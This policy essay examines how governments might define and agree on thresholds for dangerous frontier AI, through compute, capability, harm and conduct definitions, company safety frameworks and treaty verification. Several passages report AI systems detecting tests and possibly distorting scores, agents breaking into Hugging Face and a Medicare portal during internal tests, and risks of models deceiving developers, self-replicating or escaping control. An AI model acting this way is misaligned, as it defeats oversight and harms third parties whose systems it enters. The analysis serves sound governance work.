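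Models may also detect that they are being tested. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that it thought it was being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and cut emissions until it was over. An AI system could do something similar without being programmed to, and it is unclear how much this already distorts capability scores. Cheating can also raise a score, as it would have if OpenAI's agents had used stolen answers to the ExploitGym test. Testers can reduce both problems by keeping the tasks secret and making them look like ordinary work, but a developer that knows the tasks could still train its model to fail them.

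A single score for general ability, like an average of a laboratory's ratings, can hide a dangerous strength. Ho and colleagues' scale predicts most benchmark results fairly well, but Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding test and lower than predicted on one that involved images.

### Harm

California and New York define danger by its consequences. Under the Californian law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

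- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyber attack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York's law uses the same definition, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reported that an earlier version set the figure at 100 or more people. The governor signed the final text in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The change from 100 to 50 suggests that the figure is a convention, like the nuclear inspectors' 8 kg of plutonium, which does no harm as long as everyone uses the same number.

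But inspectors can't measure a future disaster the way they weigh plutonium. The two laws require the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but don't specify how likely the harm must be. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a full risk threshold includes both a severity and a likelihood. Under American aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Aviation regulators can draw on decades of flights and well-understood failures, while AI evaluators have little comparable data. An article on the OECD's website, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describes a discussion during the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris at which some participants made this point. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss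 thresholds for it.

Two honest forecasts could be far apart. In an invented example, two governments see the same test results for a model that is good at virology, and both think a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. One thinks the model raises the yearly chance of such an attack by 0.001 percentage points, and the other thinks the increase is 0.1 percentage points. The first government therefore expects 0.1 extra deaths a year and the second expects 10. Neither could show that the other was wrong, and a government that wanted its own companies to carry on could choose the lower number. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may give people a reason to produce artificially low estimates.

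Harm figures are also a bad basis for early warning. California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which must involve death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal injured nobody and did little damage, so it would probably not have counted unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI. An agreement that copied this definition would miss the kind of incident that alarmed governments in 2026.

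Drafters should also be careful with exceptions. The Californian law leaves out risks from information that is already public in much the same form, which is sensible because assessors then have to ask what the model adds. It also leaves out the lawful activity of the federal government. If every party to a treaty claimed that exception, the treaty would not restrain any government from using a dangerous model in ways it had decided were lawful.

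### Conduct

A ban on conduct applies regardless of the model's size or ability. The EU's AI Act, for example, prohibits using AI for subliminal manipulation and for public social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article by supporters of such bans, distinguishes bans on what people use AI for from bans on how AI behaves. A terrorist who used AI to design a pathogen would violate a ban on that use. Under a ban on the corresponding behaviour, the developer would be at fault if its model gave the terrorist dangerous help, even if the terrorist had tricked the model.

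The best-known campaign for bans of this kind is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which began on 22 September 2025 with backing from more than 200 prominent people and over 50 organisations. It urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The text lists risks such as engineered pandemics and mass unemployment but leaves governments to decide what the red lines should be.

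As of early December 2026, governments have not met this deadline, and they almost certainly won't. The New York and Paris declarations are not enforceable, and neither names anything an AI system must never do.

A ban on conduct can last for decades because, like the general-purpose criterion in the weapons conventions, it covers methods that its drafters never imagined. But it has to describe the forbidden act precisely enough for people to recognise it. The article gives "power-seeking" as a hard case and suggests defining it as an action that substantially increases the system's capability to achieve goals in future. That definition would arguably cover an agent that asked its user for a password or installed a useful program. "Autonomous self-replication", in which a system copies or improves itself without human approval, is easier to define because investigators can look for the copies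 and the approval.

Proving that a system will never do something is harder still. Suppose a tester sends a model 3,000 randomly chosen dangerous requests and it refuses them all. By a standard statistical rule, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A million similar requests could still produce up to about 1,000 dangerous answers. Real attackers succeed more often than random requests do, because they search for wording that works.

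The article admits that the developers of today's language models probably cannot prove that their systems will avoid the forbidden behaviours. It argues that regulators should demand proof anyway, as they do for nuclear power, and that developers who can't supply it should design safer kinds of system. Demanding proof makes sense if the danger is great enough, but it would turn a ban on a behaviour into a ban on most current models, which the American government would almost certainly not sign. Governments could more easily agree to prohibit certain uses and to require developers to fix a forbidden behaviour quickly once someone finds it.

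A ban on uses is also hard for a rival to check. Investigators usually learn of a forbidden use after it has happened, if at all, and a state that secretly used AI to design weapons would deny it.

### Why drafts combine the definitions

| Definition | Known before training | Checkable by a rival | Resistant to gaming | Stable over time | Close to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Only with access to data centres or their records | Partly | No | No |
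| Capability | No | Yes for public models; others need access | Only with fixed testing rules | Mostly | Fairly |
| Harm | No | Only after it happens | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conduct | The rule is, but a breach is not | Behaviour partly, by testing; secret uses rarely | Depends on the wording | Yes | Depends on the act |

Inspectors can measure only compute before training starts, but compute is a poor guide to danger. Capability is a much better guide, and testers can measure it before anyone gets hurt, but only once there is a model to test. So drafts tend to use compute to decide which models evaluators examine, and capability to decide which models face restrictions. Koessler and colleagues recommend this division. *The California Report*, by advisers to the state government, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also say that compute works best as a first filter. Their agreement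 helps, although the companies would probably also like to choose the tests.

The parties can still use harm to decide where to put the capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues suggest setting the level of risk society will accept, tracing how an AI system could lead to the harm, and finding the capability at which the risk becomes too high. The estimates would be rough, but governments would argue about them once, during the negotiations, rather than every time a company finished a model. Bans on conduct can then cover people who deliberately use a permitted model to cause grave harm.

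The filter should be low, because testing a harmless model unnecessarily does much less harm than leaving a dangerous one unexamined. It should also allow for the time the parties need to change it. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than two years to add Novichok agents to its lists. If an AI agreement were as slow and a dangerous capability needed 10²⁵ FLOP today, the filter would have to start at about 10²⁴ if the compute needed fell threefold each year, and at about 3 × 10²³ if it fell sixfold. If it fell sixtyfold, the filter would have to start near 3 × 10²¹, which is so low that it would exclude very few models. For comparison, the levels at which draft treaties would forbid training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026).

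If the parties could change the training-compute threshold faster, they could set it higher and spare many small developers. The EU lets the Commission amend its threshold without passing a new law, although the European Parliament or the member states can object. Some dangerous models would still fall below any threshold, especially those fine-tuned from larger models or those that do most of their computing while answering. An agreement could therefore let any party request tests of a particular model, whatever its training compute. The requesting party should have to show some evidence, or rivals would use the procedure to delay each other's products.

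## Getting states to accept one threshold

Governments have promised once before to find shared thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 states and the European Union pledged to identify when frontier AI would pose severe risks without suitable protections, and to develop proposals before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The United States joined the pledge, but China did not. The Paris summit produced no shared threshold, and the United States and Britain did not even sign its general statement.

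At Seoul, companies separately promised to set their own thresholds, and most have done so. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR compared twelve company policies in 2025 and found capability thresholds in nine. CeSIA, the French group that called the Paris Call too weak, coordinated the paper, which looks for a minimum standard common to the rules of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

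### One model under three sets of rules

The three companies' rules on cyber attacks, as Anterola and colleagues tabulate them, amount to this:

| Company and version | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | The model automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | Without human help, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
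| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No threshold. An earlier version described the danger but left the threshold undecided |

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which appeared on 7 April 2026, shows how much the differences matter. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested it on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. Mythos completed all 32 steps in six out of ten runs. No model from before 2026 had ever completed them all.

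Mythos would have counted as High under OpenAI's rules. The test result is not enough to classify it under Google DeepMind's rules, because someone would still have to estimate how much extra harm the model would do in the world and decide whether that was "severe". Anthropic's own rules had no cyber threshold that obliged the company to take precautions, though it could still choose to take them.

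Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which completed the same attack in two runs out of ten. OpenAI rated it High under its formal rules, added protections and set up a programme for trusted users. The earlier model had done better on the test but had not triggered its developer's formal rules.

Companies also keep revising their frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went from version 3.0 in February to version 3.4 on 8 July. The original policy had committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In April, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gained a lower tier of "tracked" levels for some dangers, though not for cyber attacks. By August, OpenAI was rewriting its framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules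 after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). If a treaty only required companies to follow their own frameworks, its requirements would change whenever a company published a new version.

Anterola and colleagues found no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical rating in the other two companies' rules, so there is not yet anything to harmonise at the top of the scale. OpenAI first rated a model Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. In November it gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating and released it only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

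One passage in Google DeepMind's framework would be especially harmful in a treaty. It lets the company consider what other public models can do when judging whether a release is acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and have few protections, the company's own release probably adds little risk. This reasoning is sensible for one company, but two companies could each use the other's model to justify a release. A non-party could also lower the standard for every party by publishing a poorly protected model.

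### Turning a capability into expected harm

To compare rules that depend on ability with rules that depend on harm, Anterola and colleagues convert both into expected harm, which is the average yearly damage. For one route of attack, the added harm is

*s* × (*N*₁ × *P*₁ × *h*₁ − *N*₀ × *P*₀ × *h*₀),

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the harm from each success. The figures marked 1 are with AI and those marked 0 are without it. The factor *s* depends on how the developer releases the model, and equals 1 if any customer can use it online.

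One of their ten routes is ransomware against large companies, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment. Without AI they assume 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% chance of success and $4 million of harm each time, or $100 billion in all. They then assume that a model like Mythos adds 10% more attempts and that 60% of these succeed, as in the British test. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion, before the release factor:

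| Who can use the model | Factor | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, because the developer has published its parameters | 2 | $24 billion |
| Any customer online | 1 | $12 billion |
| Any customer online, with extra safety filters | 0.55 | $6.6 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.009 | $108 million |
| The developer's own staff | about 0 | about 0 |

Anterola and colleagues call all these values illustrative, and the result is very sensitive to them. The $12 billion figure is based on the assumption that criminals who were already attacking gain nothing from the model. If their success rate also rose to 60%, the formula would give $32 billion. The paper also estimates the chance of success by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage of an attack, which gives 8.4% instead of 60%. At that rate, the extra attempts would cause about $1.7 billion of harm.

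The release factors are also guesses, and the last one looks wrong after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal this summer. This happened during internal tests, when no customer had access to the agents. The method counts only harm that people do with a model, so a treaty would need a separate rule for harm that a model does when its developer loses control of it.

Across all ten routes, public access to a model like Mythos adds an estimated $67.9 billion a year in damage. The paper compares this with the $1 billion threshold in California's law, but that threshold applies to a single incident, while most of the $67.9 billion comes from large numbers of small crimes such as phishing. More importantly, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still score about $49.9 billion. Both models would be far above the threshold, so the dollar estimate is little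 help in deciding where to set it.

Anterola and colleagues base their proposed floor on a model's performance in the 32-step attack rather than on the dollar figures. Extra protections would begin once a model completes the whole attack in a fixed number of runs, with a budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). The token budget has to be fixed because models do better with more tokens, and nobody has found the point where the improvement stops.

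The proposed rule tries to guard against lucky results by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. This does not work, because with the type of interval chosen, a single success is always enough. A model that succeeds in 5% of runs would have a 40% chance of triggering the rule in 10 runs and a 92% chance in 50, so a developer would prefer to run the test as few times as possible. The parties would have to fix the number of runs, or require the lower end of the interval to be above something like 5%. With a 95% interval, Mythos's six successes out of ten would meet that requirement and GPT-5.5's two would not.

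Despite this flaw, the floor is a promising starting point for an agreement, because an outside tester can run the same attack on any model it can use. But the floor will soon stop distinguishing between leading models. The paper proposes higher steps for models that find unknown vulnerabilities by themselves or break into well-defended targets. Judging by GPT-6 Cyber, the parties would probably need those steps immediately.

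### Biology and automated research

The paper sets no floor for biological weapons. The three companies' wording is closer here than for cyber attacks, since all three have a threshold for helping people with limited skills or resources. But Anthropic has said it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the company's lower threshold.

States lack evidence on which to base a threshold. Testers can count successful break-ins, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can check an estimate against experience. Existing tests also cover only parts of the work such an attack requires. Leading models score about 52% on a test of practical virology problems, compared with about 22% for experts. Yet in Anthropic's trials, access to Claude Opus 4.5 improved people's written plans by a factor of 1.97, just under the company's warning level of 2, and a later model seemed slightly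 less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so the difference between the models could be noise.

A biological threshold should count a model's help with planning as well as its help with the physically difficult stages, such as obtaining materials and spreading the agent. Anterola and colleagues would eventually count only the physical stages, because they think help with planning leaves the overall chance of success unchanged. But in their own formula, the overall chance is the product of the chances at each stage. If a model raises the chance of a workable plan from 40% to 80% and the later stages stay at 1%, the overall chance rises from 0.4% to 0.8%. That is still low, but the expected number of deaths doubles.

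Automated AI research, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, has no single route to harm, so the paper proposes a threshold based on the speed of progress. A model crosses it if AI progress runs at five times its past trend for at least three months. The number comes from the companies' own rules. OpenAI's rules refer to progress at five times the 2024 rate for "several months", and Anthropic's refer to twice the normal rate, which the paper interprets as lasting a year. Three months at five times the trend and a year at twice the trend both produce one extra year's worth of progress.

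The paper measures progress with a capability index like the one Ho and colleagues built from benchmark scores. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 on Anthropic's version, and Mythos scored 161 when it appeared 134 days later. That is about 43.6 points a year, 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4. Mythos did not cross the threshold under this rule.

However, a company that kept up Mythos's pace would gain a full extra year of progress in a little over seven months without ever triggering a limit set at five times the trend. The parties could close this gap by counting the extra progress over any twelve-month period. They would also have to decide whether the cause of the speedup matters, because a company could speed up just by buying more chips.

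### What experts agreed on

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on what specialists would accept. In autumn 2024, 166 experts rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though not everyone rated every statement.

Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). They also agreed that conflicts of interest could influence how people set thresholds (1.54), that governments should be able to enforce them (1.46) and that thresholds should be the same internationally (1.14). They firmly rejected leaving the decision to companies alone (−1.43) and leaned against leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). Most preferred panels that also include academics, civil society and the people affected.

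Training compute divided them more than anything else. They were close to neutral on having compute thresholds at all (0.28), but agreed that compute alone should not decide whether a system is unacceptably dangerous (1.20). People from the private sector leaned against using compute even to choose which models need closer scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else leaned in favour (0.79). The two groups split in the same way over separate thresholds for open-weight models. The companies that would have to report their compute under the combined approach in the previous section are therefore the most likely to resist it.

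The experts gave lukewarm support (0.50) to pausing development when a model crosses a capability threshold, and stronger support (0.83) if the developer had no adequate protections. When they were asked whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release, their answers averaged zero.

An agreement between governments needs wider support than this survey shows. About two thirds of the respondents who gave a location lived in the United States, Britain, France or Canada. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that asking so many questions about thresholds may have implied that thresholds are a good idea. The survey was done before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds about pauses.

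### Which dangers governments put first

Many poorer countries worry at least as much about being left without AI as about its dangers. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capacity, and more than 140 countries sponsored it. A country can have both concerns, and Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia all joined the Seoul pledge.

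A threshold can create a conflict between restricting dangerous models and letting countries defend themselves. If a model above the threshold is available only to customers vetted in California, a bank in Nairobi may have to defend itself without the tool that found the flaws in its software. An agreement that guaranteed access for trusted defenders in every member state would give countries like Kenya a reason to join.

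A threshold in dollars would also count harm in rich countries more heavily. Sierra Leone's economy produces less than $10 billion a year, so an attack that destroyed a twentieth of its annual output would fall short of California's $1 billion threshold. Drafters could add thresholds for deaths or for damage as a share of the affected country's economy.

According to the White House, the United States and China have agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which researchers usually use for AI much smarter than humans. That meaning would exclude a model that could coach a beginner through making a pathogen, as well as the agent that broke into the Medicare portal. If the two governments just mean AI in general, the term covers every chatbot. Unless they define it, a developer couldn't tell from a promise to control super intelligence which models to test.

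The evidence of common ground is better on specific dangers. The declaration both countries accepted in Britain in 2023 singled out risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. In March 2024 a group of Western and Chinese scientists proposed red lines, which Schuett and colleagues list. Under these, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly increase its own power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyber attacks by itself, or deceive its makers about any of this. The scientists could not commit their governments, but the list shows that experts on both sides can describe the danger in the same words.

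Biological weapons are probably the easiest danger for the governments to start with, as Heslop and Keep suggested. Cyber attack is harder to agree on because both countries use it against foreign targets, and each may hesitate to restrict a capability its spies want. Unfortunately, testers can measure the danger of cyber attack best, so the threshold that negotiators agree on most easily may be one that is harder to measure.

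### Who measures and who changes the number

The developer should not be the only one to test its model, because the experts were very worried about conflicts of interest. They preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or companies (0.79). The parties to an international agreement would also have to recognise one another's testers. Neither China nor the United States is likely to accept a verdict on its models from the other's laboratories unless its own testers can repeat the work.

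Tests of the same model will sometimes produce different results. Britain's institute first reported that Mythos completed the simulated attack in three runs out of ten, and later reported six out of ten. Both results are above zero, so the proposed floor would have restricted the model both times. A threshold of five in ten would have cleared it in April and restricted it later. The parties should therefore avoid a threshold close to current models' scores, and name a third tester in advance to settle disputes.

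The parties also need a fast way to revise the threshold. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High in April and Astra Critical on 1 September, a little over four months later. The Chemical Weapons Convention's 90-day procedure for technical changes would take up most of that time even if nobody objected. A technical committee could tighten a threshold at once, subject to a later majority vote of the parties, while loosening one should require the vote first. A rival could abuse immediate tightening to delay a competitor's launch, so the committee should have to publish its evidence, leaving out dangerous details, and apply the new threshold to every party's models.

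Between revisions, the hard cases will be models that might be over the threshold. Companies already have a workable approach, which is to act on that possibility without waiting for proof. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, more than three weeks before it decided that the model was. OpenAI and Anthropic have also applied their lower biological thresholds to models as a precaution, without proof that the models had crossed them. An agreement could require any developer that cannot rule out a dangerous capability to act as if the model has it. Because the biological tests are so weak, this would probably bring most frontier models under the biological rules immediately. Some companies have accepted this for their own models, but Washington may not agree to require it of every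 company.

A new threshold would also have to apply to models already in use. A company can restrict a model on its own servers within hours, but it can't restrict an open-weight model once others have downloaded it. Parties should therefore judge an open-weight model before publication by the threshold they expect to need in a year or two.

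## Choosing the controls and checking compliance

Once the parties agree on a threshold, they have to decide what a government or developer must do when a model crosses it. The possible controls range from a phone call between governments to a ban on research:

| Control | What it could prevent | Main cost | What parties must reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices and hotlines | Retaliation for an accident | Embarrassment | Incidents and their causes |
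| Common tests with published results | Releasing a dangerous model unknowingly | Testers' time and short delays | Models, sometimes before release |
| Bans on particular uses | Some openly harmful uses | Military and intelligence options | Almost nothing |
| Security for model weights | Theft of a dangerous model | Slower work and costlier data centres | Security arrangements, to an auditor |
| Licences above a threshold | Training or release without adequate protections | Delay, and power for the licensing office | Plans, test results and training records |
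| Caps on training | Models that need more computing than the cap allows | The benefits of better models | Where the chips are and what they do |
| Limits on research | Methods that make dangerous models cheaper | Scientific freedom and lost discoveries | Who the researchers are and what they study |

American investment law offers a useful test for these controls. Agreements between companies and CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments, must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, as a former CFIUS official explains in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The light controls that governments have adopted mostly fail this test, and the strictest controls need kinds of verification that nobody has tried on a large scale.

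### Notices, tests and promises

The United States and China have started with the lightest control, a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes it as a confidence-building measure, meaning a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. It has no enforcement or verification. The best-known precedent is the direct line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after urgent messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

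An AI hotline would be most useful after an accident like the attack on Hugging Face, which did not know for days who had broken in. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, Beijing might have blamed the American government and retaliated. A call from Washington could prevent that, but only if the AI's developer had noticed the attack and told Washington.

No federal law requires American developers to report safety incidents to the government, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. China's government has more power over its companies but divides their supervision among several agencies, some of which lack the technical staff to judge an incident. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* also finds that neither country has a mature system for governing frontier AI. A treaty that creates a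 hotline should therefore also require each party to set a deadline for its developers to report incidents to their own government. A two-day deadline seems feasible, since OpenAI reported an incident to New South Wales within that time.

The duty also needs a broad definition of an incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the European definition could exclude a serious incident that caused no physical damage. The European Commission has tried to fix this by including serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. An agreement could require a report whenever an AI system enters someone else's computers without permission, even if it does no damage, which would have covered the Medicare breach.

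Governments would learn more from common tests than from incident reports, because testers can find a danger before it hurts anyone. But governments learn little from tests whose results stay secret. The American testing centre says it has carried out about 40 evaluations, but American authorities have not said which models it tested, according to Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*. The centre is also poorly funded. Delo puts its annual budget at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's institute, although American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one.

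A criminal could use published scores to choose a model, so the parties could publish whether a model crossed the threshold and keep the tasks and detailed answers secret. Tests alone would not stop a developer from releasing a model with an alarming score. Their main value in an agreement between rivals might be to change a sceptical government's estimate of the risk.

A promise not to use AI for a particular purpose is even easier to make. MIRI's *Summary* describes a staged plan in which the United States and China would begin with a joint commitment not to use AI for purposes such as cyber attacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries made a similar commitment in September 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would use cyber attacks to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer Chinese break-ins afterwards, though the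 decline had begun earlier, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. A ban on uses is worth having if it is easy to negotiate, but no party should give up anything important in return for it.

### Rules for developers

Someone who steals a model's weights (its trained parameters) can remove its protections, even if the developer tested the model thoroughly. Every rule about releases therefore depends on the developer keeping the weights secure. Rob Wiblin, a podcaster who covers AI, thinks it's entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. He suggests in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Congress could require companies to fix their security before they train more powerful models.

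If he is right, China would have less reason than the United States to want strict security everywhere. But a government would benefit from protecting its own companies' models even if no other country did the same, so this is one of the easier duties to accept. Compliance is awkward to verify because an auditor's report on a company's defences would be valuable to spies. Each country could audit its own companies and tell the other parties only whether they passed, but a suspicious rival would learn little from that. Security also doesn't help with models whose developers choose to publish the weights, so an agreement would need a separate rule for publication.

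Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model above the threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that countries require both advance approval and reports on how companies use their data centres, and that an international agency monitor the national systems. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews treaty proposals made since 2023 and recommends using a training compute threshold to regulate development, backed by audits.

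The United States has already done something like this informally. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the Trump administration in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June, and it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. So the administration rejects global regulation but will intervene at home when a model worries it. Without a published standard, though, a company cannot know in advance what it must do, and a foreign government cannot tell whether safety was the real reason.

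On 30 November, Dario Amodei proposed a more formal system for the United States. Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and the government could block a model that failed independent tests. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown...* reports that he also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Congressman Greg Casar replied that slowing down was not enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei thinks a pause or ban is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such AI first. His company would lose business under a ban, but his worry about other states is a good reason to negotiate with them.

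Outsiders could not tell whether a company was respecting the waiting period, because the forbidden work would happen on its own computers. Amodei therefore wants independent evaluators inside companies, with access like an employee's. China has no such evaluators, although its regulators can inspect training data and algorithms. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that China's binding rules apply to companies that provide AI services to the public. A model used only inside a company could therefore fall outside them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal during internal work, so an agreement should cover internal use in both countries.

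Two law professors, Martin and Kelly (2026), make a case for limits of this kind in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*. They argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the second invented game described earlier, restraint is rational only if each state is confident enough that the other will hold back. Audits could provide some of that confidence. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they therefore argue that states can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that people can verify, report and independently audit.

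Containment during tests is one limit that could be audited. An agreement could bar developers from connecting agents above the threshold to the open internet until the agents had passed certain tests. The developer would log every connection leaving the test environment. An auditor would compare a random sample of the logs with the network provider's records, which the developer could not edit, and report any mismatch to the government. Other parties to the agreement would receive the result without seeing the model or its training data.

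The White House Accord, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, contains some of the necessary parts. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee that reads the auditors' reports. But the accord is voluntary and does not specify who the auditors will be or what they must test. The former CFIUS official points out that the companies only "believe" they "should" do most of these things.

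Who pays the auditor also matters. Arthur Andersen earned more from the energy company Enron in 2000 for consulting and other services than for auditing, and approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. An AI company that could choose and dismiss its own auditor would have similar influence over it. In an agreement between rivals, governments might pressure auditors too, since no government wants to admit that its leading company broke the rules. The auditor should therefore have to send its findings to its own government and the other parties at the same time.

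### The MIRI draft

A cap on training is stricter than a licence because no amount of testing or protection makes a run above the cap legal. The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, a draft from 2023, proposed international limits on training compute. GPT-4, which appeared that March, is thought to have been the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. By 2025 about 30 models had passed that level, according to MIRI, so a cap set there would have affected only the leading developer at first but much of the industry within two years.

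The most detailed of the strict proposals is the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI in November 2025. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models using more than 10²³ FLOP. The second limit is needed because many models trained above the first limit already exist, some with published weights. Governments cannot recall published weights, but they could try to stop people from making those models much more capable.

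A developer would need written approval before starting a training run that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It would have to show inspectors its training code and data and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be present, and either could refuse approval. The draft applies this to every party, so a French company training a general-purpose model with 5 × 10²² FLOP would need permission from both the US and China.

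Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction, which should make it harder to pass off working chips as scrap.

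Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would decide by consensus and appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which would keep the registers, monitor the chips and propose changes to thresholds. Either member of the council could veto the technical body's decisions. The 30-day emergency power described earlier would let the head tighten a threshold, but both governments would have to approve keeping the change.

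Amendments would also need only the council's consensus, which would make the agreement much easier to change than the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). A review conference would meet every three years. A party that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three under the NPT, and cooperate while the others made sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge serious drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, companies and investors would lose money, and inspections might expose secrets. Governments could also abuse the power to track researchers and monitor computers. They reply to this last objection that the present course is more dangerous, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. Someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely will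 find this unconvincing, and the draft depends on the most important governments coming to fear superintelligence.

The draft argues for stopping early because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once such a model exists, inspectors must control how people use it as well as how they train new ones, which is far more intrusive. This argument may be out of date, because OpenAI has since rated two of its models Critical for cyber attack. If governments adopted the draft today, they would probably need controls on use as well.

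The draft's inspection rule is seriously flawed because it requires the council's consensus for a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspicious site). The United States could therefore block an inspection in Nevada, and China could block one in Guizhou. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. An AI agreement should copy that rule, or at least deny the accused state a vote.

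The limits also leave a loophole. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster allowed without monitoring, would need about two years to reach the main cap. This is half the time given earlier because they assume less precise arithmetic. But at the same speed, those chips would reach the 10²³ limit on further training in about 73 days. Someone could therefore train a published model past that limit on hardware that inspectors never see. The parties would have to lower the size at which clusters must be monitored or accept that they could not enforce this limit very well.

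### Why the draft also limits research

As training methods improve, a cap on computing becomes less effective and inspectors must find smaller clusters. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, training that needs 1,000 chips today would need 111 in two years and about 4 in five. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which the draft describes as undesirable as well as impractical.

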